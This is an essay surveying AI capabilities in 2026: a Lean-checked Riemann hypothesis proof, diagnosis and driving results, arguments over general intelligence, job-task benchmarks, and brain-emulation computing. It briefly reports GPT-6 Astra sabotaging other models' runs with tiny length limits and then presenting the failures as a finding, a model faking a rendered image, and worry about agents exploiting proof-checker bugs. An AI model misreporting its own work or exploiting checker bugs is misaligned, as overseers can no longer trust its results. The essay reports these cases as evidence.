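Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement.

A long program could change a definition or assume what it is supposed to prove, so Alpöge's code might not have proved that exact statement. To check, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Lean's standard mathematics library, and two programs compared it with what the code had proved. The proof relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

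In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless asked to. The remedy is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

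The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof had passed all four tests. By November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had shortened it to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the short version too. His own readable account, a 265-page draft, still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but still can't fully follow why.

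### How much of the mathematics was the machine's

The human baseline for these proofs is the entire mathematics profession, which had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, broadly supports this. He chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered Claude to the right place to try them, but he also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

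Marcus is right that this proof came from a partnership, but his objection doesn't apply to the other results, where people chose the problems and the models produced the mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI's October results came mostly from a single prompt each. Go Check Yourself reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the invariant subspace proof and improved its presentation, and that they credit the proof to the model.

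A list of solved open problems still gives a lopsided comparison between machines and people. People have already solved the problems they find manageable, so every solution the machine finds counts as a win over people, and the list omits problems that people can solve and the machine can't. It also leaves out the invention of new theories and fruitful conjectures. OpenAI calls its own manuscripts a form of raw research data and has asked mathematicians to organise groups to understand them.

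### Diagnosis and driving

Mistakes in medicine and driving can hurt people, so trials are slower and the evidence is harder to interpret. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, starting with limited information, then asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, against 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

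The journal's cases favour a system with very wide knowledge, because they often involve rare diseases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. A panel of the right specialists might have done much better than 36 percent. The system still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which weakens this objection.

Simulation also limits both sets of results. A real patient may describe symptoms badly, forget to mention a drug, or look much sicker than the test results suggest. The doctor has to notice this and then treat the patient, often before the diagnosis is certain. In a simulated case, findings are available on request, and the case ends when somebody names the disease. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO reasons better than generalists from the information it obtains, and much weaker evidence that patients would do better under its care.

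Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles on real roads up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

That baseline includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, but the average is a fair standard for public safety because passengers and pedestrians share the road with all these drivers. The mileage is still too small to compare deaths. At roughly the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

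The crash figures also come mostly from city streets, where Waymo has done most of its driving. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Almost any licensed driver would know to stop behind the police, so Waymo's excellent average, like KataGo's, hid a failure that looks elementary to a person.

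All the cars run the same software, so they probably share any flaw, and one update can correct it in every car. According to Carscoops, Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, and one of them still had no fix.

### What the successes share

Most of these tasks have a clear goal, a cheap way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and a large supply of practice.

| Task | What counts as success | Where the practice comes from |
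|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Winning the game | Millions of games of self-play |
| Protein shapes | Matching the measured structure | About 170,000 known structures |
| Hurricane paths | Matching where the storm went | Decades of weather records |
| Mathematical proof | Acceptance by a checker | Repeated attempts at checkable problems |
| Driving | Arriving without a crash | Simulation and miles on the road |
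| Diagnosis | Matching the known diagnosis | Medical texts and past cases |

The argument about checkable answers predicts this pattern, but part of it comes from how people choose what to measure. Comparing a machine with a person requires a score, and scores are easiest to produce where the goal is clear. If machines were already better than people at comforting a friend or running a school, a table like this one would not show it. The choice of tests probably isn't the whole explanation, because researchers have tested models on judging research proposals, where feedback is scarce, and the best models did little better than chance.

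Diagnosis fits the pattern least well, because a program cannot be allowed to practise on millions of real patients and learn from its mistakes. But doctors have already made those mistakes and written down what the patient turned out to have. A large written record can evidently replace much of the trial and error, which makes medicine more promising for machines than a field that keeps few records of outcomes.

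### Whether "narrow" still describes these systems

Deep Blue played only chess, and AlphaZero was slightly broader. AlphaZero used the same learning method to master chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own trained network, and the chess network could not play Go. AlphaFold, DeepMind's hurricane model and Waymo's driving software are also specialized.

The language models are more general. GPT-6 Astra, which did the physics calculations, also learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and its developers did not build it for either task. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software and answers ordinary questions. The tests are narrower than the models, since a set of 50 physics problems measures only one kind of ability.

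A general model can cover more tasks if it can run specialist programs such as Stockfish, but someone has to provide those programs, and for many jobs none exist. The best results in Go, protein structure prediction, hurricane forecasting and driving come from separate systems, and nobody has yet shown one machine that can match them all.

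## Whether these successes amount to general intelligence

Some researchers think a machine can be generally intelligent without matching every specialist program. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that language models already have human-level general intelligence. The article drew published replies from researchers who think that good results on many tests don't amount to general intelligence.

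### The case that it is already here

Chen and his co-authors informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson explains in an account for the University of California that this requires both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well within those fields. A machine doesn't need perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. It also doesn't have to think as people do, or exceed them.

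They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

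They held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They did not require the top tier, since very few people reach it. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 arguably reach it in one field.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their answers to objections.

| Objection to calling the models intelligent | Reply by Chen and his co-authors |
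|---|---|
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently |
| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio |
| They don't set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |
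| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if things were different |

The reply about chess masters is the weakest. It shows that two people can be equally good at chess, but the one who learned in a year is still the better learner, and learning is a large part of what makes people adaptable. A better reply became available later that year, when the best models learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people needed.

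In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out a different problem with the reply about bodies. If general intelligence means doing almost everything a human mind can do, then it seems to include controlling a body, and a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. Chen and his co-authors can avoid this problem by limiting their claim to tasks a person could do at a keyboard. That would still be a very large claim, but it would exclude physical work such as housework and surgery.

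### Whether good answers are enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. A machine could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation, but nobody would call the machine intelligent. Maudlin thinks people infer intelligence in one another partly because they know others have similar brains and learned in similar ways. A computer trained on human writing lacks that background, so he thinks the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a computer.

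The table shows that behaviour can't strictly prove intelligence, but it is less useful as an account of language models. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. No real machine can store replies to all those strings, so one that handles new questions well must be working out many of its answers. Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large, but says this doesn't matter to a point about concepts.

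In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer evidence that different processes can produce similar answers. In an experiment on news sources, language models often classified a source's reliability as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. A test that recorded only the final classifications would not have shown this difference.

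They also argue that Chen and his co-authors have lowered the standard, because "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar environments. Their argument about mathematics is much less convincing now. They described the proofs that models had produced by early 2026 as mostly rapid recombination of existing techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes obscure rather than deep, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. Their point about misplaced confidence doesn't depend on how hard the problems are, and it matters a great deal to anyone deciding when to trust an answer.

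### Why one skill may not predict another

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how people and machines form concepts, makes jaggedness her main objection. In people, she writes in The Yale Review, one kind of skill often predicts ability at similar skills, but in AI it does not. She gives an example from research at Apple:

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have?

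The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the small kiwis still count. A solver that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Irrelevant details like the kiwis' size made several models do much worse on problems they could otherwise solve. It would be very strange for a mathematician to make this mistake regularly, though a careless child might.

Current models are much better at arithmetic than the ones Apple tested, so the example no longer shows what machines can't do, but it still shows why a test score can mislead. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because it had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer. Doctors had often put a ruler beside the malignant lesions. The network would have kept its excellent score on new photographs from the same clinics, but it could have failed anywhere that doctors used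 rulers differently.

Tests designed for people make this worse. A bar exam samples a small part of the law and assumes that candidates can't memorise everything, so someone who answers the sampled questions correctly probably understands the rest. That assumption may fail for a model trained on thousands of legal textbooks and perhaps some of the questions. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

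There is very good evidence for Mitchell's conclusion that people should not assume a machine has the abilities that usually accompany a skill in humans. The argument gives weaker support to the conclusion that machines with uneven abilities lack general intelligence. Human abilities are uneven too, so that conclusion depends on how much unevenness general intelligence allows.

### Whether people are general either

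Chen and his co-authors assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv defend that view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also from February 2026. They think the usual argument that people are general is circular, because it relies on defining generality as the range of things people can do.

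They ask that a definition of AGI be achievable, consistent and testable, and conclude that the popular ones each fail at least one of these requirements. Being good at every computable task isn't achievable. Matching an educated adult is achievable, but they think it's inconsistent to call that "general". Outperforming people at most economically valuable work would need a separate test for each job, and the list of jobs keeps growing.

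They would measure their alternative goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They expect specialized systems to keep outperforming general ones, and write that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AIs. Training one network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. The usual remedy is to send each task to a separate part of a larger system, which they count as a form of specialization.

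Their complaint about the word "general" doesn't affect what machines can do, and someone who finds the word misleading could say "as broad as a person" instead. Adaptability is the more useful part of the proposal, since no list of tests can cover every job that people will invent. But anyone who measures a system's learning speed still has to choose which tasks count, because it may learn board games in minutes and never learn to calm a frightened patient. Goldfeder and his co-authors limit the choice to tasks with "utility" and leave the definition of utility to others.

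### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* article, argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another. Several groups have tried to measure general intelligence instead.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates how well an AI system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it handles. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, for example, counts as superhuman narrow AI. A system reaches a general level by performing that well on most cognitive tasks,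 so it could be Competent and still fail badly at some of them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues rated the language models of the time as Emerging AGI and found no deployed system that had reached Competent AGI.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based their 2025 definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used classification of human mental abilities. They test ten abilities, including reasoning, reading and writing, memory, vision and speed, and give each up to 10 points. A well-educated adult would score 100. GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

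Adding up points lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Suppose a machine scores 95 out of 100 in nine domains and 20 in the tenth:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Score if the weak domain rises to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 95 + 20) / 10 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Geometric mean | (95^9 × 20)^(1/10) | about 81 | about 87 |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 20 | 40 |

If the pass mark is 85, the machine passes under the arithmetic mean but fails under the other two rules. Doubling the weak score raises the arithmetic mean by only two points, but it lifts the geometric mean above the pass mark.

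The score also depends on how the domains are divided. If psychologists split the weak domain into two and the machine scored 20 on both, its arithmetic mean would fall from 87.5 to about 81.4, even though the machine had not changed.

GPT-5 is an extreme case because its zero for memory storage makes its geometric mean zero, whatever it scores elsewhere. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) mentions a less severe rule that also penalises uneven scores and gives GPT-5 about 24 percent.

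The right rule depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. A model with poor long-term memory can keep notes, so a zero for memory overstates the effect of that weakness. But legal knowledge doesn't help a machine hear a wrong note. The arithmetic mean is a reasonable measure of how much a machine can do overall. Testing whether machines exceed people in every domain requires the minimum, because they don't if people remain better in even one.

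### Placing models on a human scale

Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared models with people more directly. They used a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that the difference between the two numbers predicts the model's score. The lab included groups of people in the calculation as if they were models.

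On technical and scientific tests, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the database, scored 2.81, above individual experts and slightly below committees of experts. The lab predicted that models would match top performers in October 2027.

That date already looks late for mathematics. In four and a half hours, teams of experts and exceptional students together solved 35 percent of a set of problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, though those were different problems and the model didn't have the same time limit.

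The human scale worked only after the lab removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks, most of them tests of common sense. With all 38 included, average people appeared more capable than experts. The method rates a test as hard if models do badly on it, and average people had taken many tests that are hard for models but easy for people. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, where they lost marks. The lab also had only two to four scores for most groups of people, and none for average people on the hardest tests.

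More data would probably restore the expected order of the human groups, but a single scale still wouldn't suit both people and machines, because different tasks are difficult for each. The lab's ranking therefore describes performance on technical exams. One reader objected to it that average people and experts are still employable.

### Whether models' scores rise and fall together

Psychologists measure how strongly people's scores on different mental tests correlate by looking for a *common factor*, a single number per person that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent. Researchers have now run the same analysis on language models, with each model in place of a person.

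Models' scores share a common factor too, and it is usually stronger than in people. David Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five tests. Progress over time accounts for part of this, since newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77 percent. Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found 65.6 percent.

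These results may seem to contradict Mitchell, but they answer a different question. Suppose three models take a law exam and a test of reading clocks:

| | Law exam | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 |
| Model B | 80 | 40 |
| Model C | 70 | 30 |
| Average person | 40 | 90 |

The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation among them. Yet every model is far better than people at law and far worse at reading clocks. We can infer from a common factor that a model that beats other models on one test will probably beat them on another, but not that a model that beats people on one test will beat people on another. Mitchell warns against this second inference.

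A common factor also doesn't show that a single mechanism produces the abilities. Psychologists still disagree about whether a single mechanism produces them in people. Models share much of their training text, and developers try to raise their scores on the same well-known tests, so scores would rise together even if each skill worked separately. In the study of 29 models also described in *Quantifying construct validity*, the comprehension factor correlated strongly with model size.

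Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as developers build models that specialize in reasoning. On four tests, it explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onward. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. *AGC-Bench* (2026) gives better evidence for more than one broad ability. Across 83 models, it found a common factor in creative tasks that remained after controlling for reasoning ability.

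### Tests on whole paid jobs

Exam scores may not indicate the same abilities in machines as in people, so a more direct test is to give machines work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a presentation or answering a dissatisfied customer. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Aigazine later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat the professional in 70.9 percent of comparisons, up from 38.8 percent for GPT-5 Thinking.

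The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses larger projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 of them in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. They total more than 6,000 hours of work and over $140,000 in fees. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

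The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these success rates, the last three of them from July 2026:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5 therefore succeeded on about 38 of the 240 projects. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best current success rate is probably higher. The center also gave the newer models better software, including a second AI agent that criticised each draft, so some of the improvement comes from that software.

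GPT-5.2 matched professionals on most GDPval tasks but on only 2.5 percent of these projects. Both tests count a tie as a success, so the gap must come largely from differences in the work. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which suit a language model. A freelance project may require a designer to build a 3D object in specialist software, check it from every side and notice that it looks poorly made. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models', but the metal prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional.

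Models are also poor at detecting when such work is bad. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators about older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators had accepted 6.25 percent. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. Detecting this requires opening the 3D file and looking around, which an AI judge may not do reliably.

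Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. Some digital art or programming that would take a person hours took them minutes, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. This jaggedness in paid work makes the length of a job a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent is measured against a different human specialist for each project. If the projects were spread evenly over the 23 fields, a freelancer who had mastered only one field could complete about 4 percent of them. Fable 5 is unusually broad compared with individual people, which is the comparison Chen and his co-authors suggest. But the relevant comparison for surpassing people in every domain is with the best person for each job, and by that standard Fable 5 still fails most of the time.

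Even a perfect score wouldn't show that machines could take over these jobs. Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Employees also have to find out what a client really wants, remember what happened last month and decide which problems deserve attention.

Epoch AI tried to include more of this by testing models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A person still had to correct or redo every task they attempted. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.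 The models did better on clearly defined work, and Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

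## How much detail and computing an exact brain copy needs

A faithful copy of a human brain would have all the abilities of the original, including those that tests of language models leave out. Whether anyone could run it depends first on how much biological detail it needs, because finer detail can raise the computing required a thousandfold or more.

### Levels of detail, from groups of neurons to molecules

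Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, from a few high-level functions at level 1 to quantum interactions between molecules at level 11. For levels 3 to 10, it estimates how much memory and computing power a model of a human brain would need to run in real time.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
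|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also how proteins join into complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
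| 9 | Also where in the cell those complexes are | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | The position of every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed by multiplying the number of items in the model by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. At level 3, 10^13 connections, each needing one operation per update and 100 updates a second, require 10^15 FLOP/s. At level 9, 10^21 quantities, each needing 1,000 operations per update and a million updates a second, require 10^30 FLOP/s. They call their estimates "quite debatable" and aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

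*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest brain simulations so far, which ran on most of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The processors it used have a combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At perfect efficiency, they could simulate a brain at level 4 in real time, but one second of brain activity would take about 75 minutes at level 5 and about 14,000 years at level 9.

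### Why nobody knows which level is enough

A program can emulate an old games console without simulating the electrons in its chips. The voltages in a chip settle into clear ones and zeros, and tracking only those is enough to reproduce the console's behaviour exactly. This is an example of *scale separation*, where large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the small-scale details. Turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies keep changing the large ones.

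Brain emulation needs a separation of this kind somewhere between whole brain regions and atoms. It might exist at the synapse, if a few numbers can stand in for its chemistry, or at a smaller scale, where a model could replace individual molecules with their average concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation isn't feasible if no such separation exists.

Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so the coarsest models, which keep only averages over groups of neurons, would probably miss something. But this finding doesn't show whether the molecules inside the neuron matter too.

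Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, and the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. The consensus range is wide, since level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4. The poll was informal, and nobody had emulated a mammal's brain to test the consensus.

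Some of the uncertainty is about parts of the brain that neuroscientists don't understand well. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need to include ion channels and neuromodulators that nobody had yet discovered. They thought it might also need glial cells, the brain's main non-neuronal cells. Including glial cells would increase storage at least tenfold but computing much less, because their signals change over seconds rather than milliseconds.

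The detail needed also depends on what the copy is for. A copy that only had to work for a few days could probably leave out the growth of new neurons. If its synapses couldn't change, though, it would form no lasting memories, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect it would be severely confused.

Researchers could partly settle how much detail an exact brain copy needs by modelling the same piece of tissue at several levels and finding where the results begin to differ. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

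### Models of a single neuron

Many large simulations use a point neuron called the *leaky integrate-and-fire* model. Its voltage follows one equation:

τ × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*_rest) + *R* × *I*(*t*)

- *V* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and d*V*/d*t* is how fast it changes.
- *V*_rest is the voltage the cell returns to without input, often about −70 millivolts.
- τ is the time constant, typically 10 to 20 milliseconds. A larger τ makes the voltage respond more slowly.
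- *I*(*t*) is the total input current at time *t*, and *R* is the membrane's resistance, which converts that current into a voltage.

When *V* reaches a threshold, say −50 millivolts, the program records a spike and resets *V*. The model is "leaky" because the first term on the right keeps pulling the voltage back towards rest.

Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and a steady input makes *R* × *I* equal to 25 millivolts. The voltage rises toward −45 millivolts and crosses the threshold after about 32 milliseconds. If the voltage resets to −70 millivolts after each crossing, the neuron fires about 31 times a second. With an input of 19 millivolts, the voltage levels off at −51 millivolts and the neuron never fires.

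The spike in this model is a rule that the programmer adds. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations in 1952 that produce the spike from the behaviour of ion channels:

*C* × d*V*/d*t* = *I*(*t*) − *g*_Na *m*³*h*(*V* − *E*_Na) − *g*_K *n*⁴(*V* − *E*_K) − *g*_L(*V* − *E*_L)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after *I*(*t*) are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for that kind of channel, and each *E* is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables *m*, *h* and *n*, each with its own equation, run from 0 to 1 and describe how open the channels' gates are.

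When a neuron's voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open and let in positive charge, which raises the voltage further. A moment later the sodium channels close and potassium channels open, which brings the voltage back down. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe this process. According to figures that Sandberg and Bostrom take from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, they need about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, compared with 5 for the integrate-and-fire model.

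Both models represent the neuron as a single point. In a real neuron, the voltage differs along the branches, so an input far out on a dendrite has a different effect from one next to the cell body, and neighbouring inputs can strengthen each other. A *multi-compartment* model divides the cell into short segments, each with its own equations, and calculates the current flowing between segments. This multiplies the computation needed by another 1,000 to 10,000. With 10,000 segments per neuron, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly 90 times the peak speed of the machines that Feng and colleagues used.

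Much of that detail may be unnecessary. Izhikevich designed a two-variable model that needs only 13 operations per millisecond. In his comparison, it reproduced 21 features of real neurons' firing, while Hodgkin and Huxley's equations reproduced 19. A model this simple could be enough if a neuron affects others only through the timing of its spikes. But it doesn't represent ion channels, so it can't predict what happens when a drug or neuromodulator changes one kind of channel. Somebody would have to measure that effect and add it separately.

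### Why memory and links run out before arithmetic

At 10,000 synapses per neuron, the human cortex has about 1.6 × 10^14 synapses. Suppose each neuron fires about once a second, carrying a spike across a synapse takes about 10 operations, and each synapse needs 8 bytes of memory, the roadmap's figure for level 4.

- **Synaptic events:** 1.6 × 10^14 a second.
- **Arithmetic for synapses:** 1.6 × 10^14 × 10 = 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.
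- **Arithmetic for neurons:** 16 billion integrate-and-fire neurons × 5 operations × 1,000 milliseconds = 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which adds only 5 percent.
- **Memory:** 1.6 × 10^14 × 8 bytes = about 1,300 terabytes.

The number of events is also plausible for a whole brain. AI Impacts estimates that between 18 trillion and 640 trillion signals cross the brain's connections each second.

This estimate of the arithmetic needed is several hundred times lower than the roadmap's figure for level 4, mainly because the roadmap's simulation updates everything 1,000 times a second. Here the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and most synapses are silent at any moment.

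Simulating the cortex would then take relatively little arithmetic. Each LineShine node is a separate computer with two processors and 576 gigabytes of memory, and it can do about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. In theory, 14 nodes could do all the arithmetic in real time, but holding the synapses would take more than 2,200. The synapses must also be read fast enough. Fetching 8 bytes for every event would use the full speed of the fastest memory on 160 nodes, and that memory is only a ninth of each node's total.

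Once the synapses are spread over thousands of nodes, the nodes must send one another messages about which neurons have fired. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, these messages averaged 357 bytes, and each process sent them to about 19,000 others. The links between nodes reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity.

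The CerebroSim program gets around some of this by bundling messages that are going the same way. Because spikes take time to travel along a nerve fibre, it can also send those not due for several milliseconds in the background while the processors do other work. These changes made the program between 59 and 262 percent faster overall than standard methods. Even so, the simulation sustained only about 1 percent of its processors' peak speed. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say that mammal-sized simulations in general are limited more by memory and the links between processors than by processing power.

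Programmers can also save memory by not storing the synapses. If a program used a random-number formula to choose the connections, it can rerun the formula whenever a neuron fires and get the same connections. In a test on a small part of the brain model, Feng and colleagues reduced memory use to 22 percent of the original this way. Izhikevich used the same idea in 2005 to simulate 100 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, though one second of activity took 50 days to compute.

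This method can't work for a copy of a particular person, because that person's synapses reflect what they have learned, and nobody has a formula that would regenerate them. The copy would have to store them all, so simulations with random wiring understate how much memory it would need.

### What the largest simulations copied and what they made up

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland chose detail over size. By 2008 it was modelling about 10,000 branching neurons from a rat's cortex, and its later model of one region had 4.2 million. Because the team had no map of the synapses in that tissue, it placed digital versions of real neurons in a virtual piece of cortex and inferred the connections from where their branches came close together.

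According to Scientific American, other neuroscientists objected that the project's detailed model would reveal no more about the brain than simpler ones, while using far more computing. In a 2017 article in *Science*, the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticized large brain projects more broadly, arguing that collecting data and building simulations on an industrial scale wouldn't produce understanding without theories to guide the work.

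Sandberg and Bostrom offer a partial reply. They think engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole, using only a complete description of its parts and the rules by which those parts affect one another. But Blue Brain didn't have a complete description, and its team had to decide how to fill the gaps. A model with so many adjustable numbers can match recordings for the wrong reasons, and modellers need some theory to notice when it does. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would take some understanding of what the parts do.

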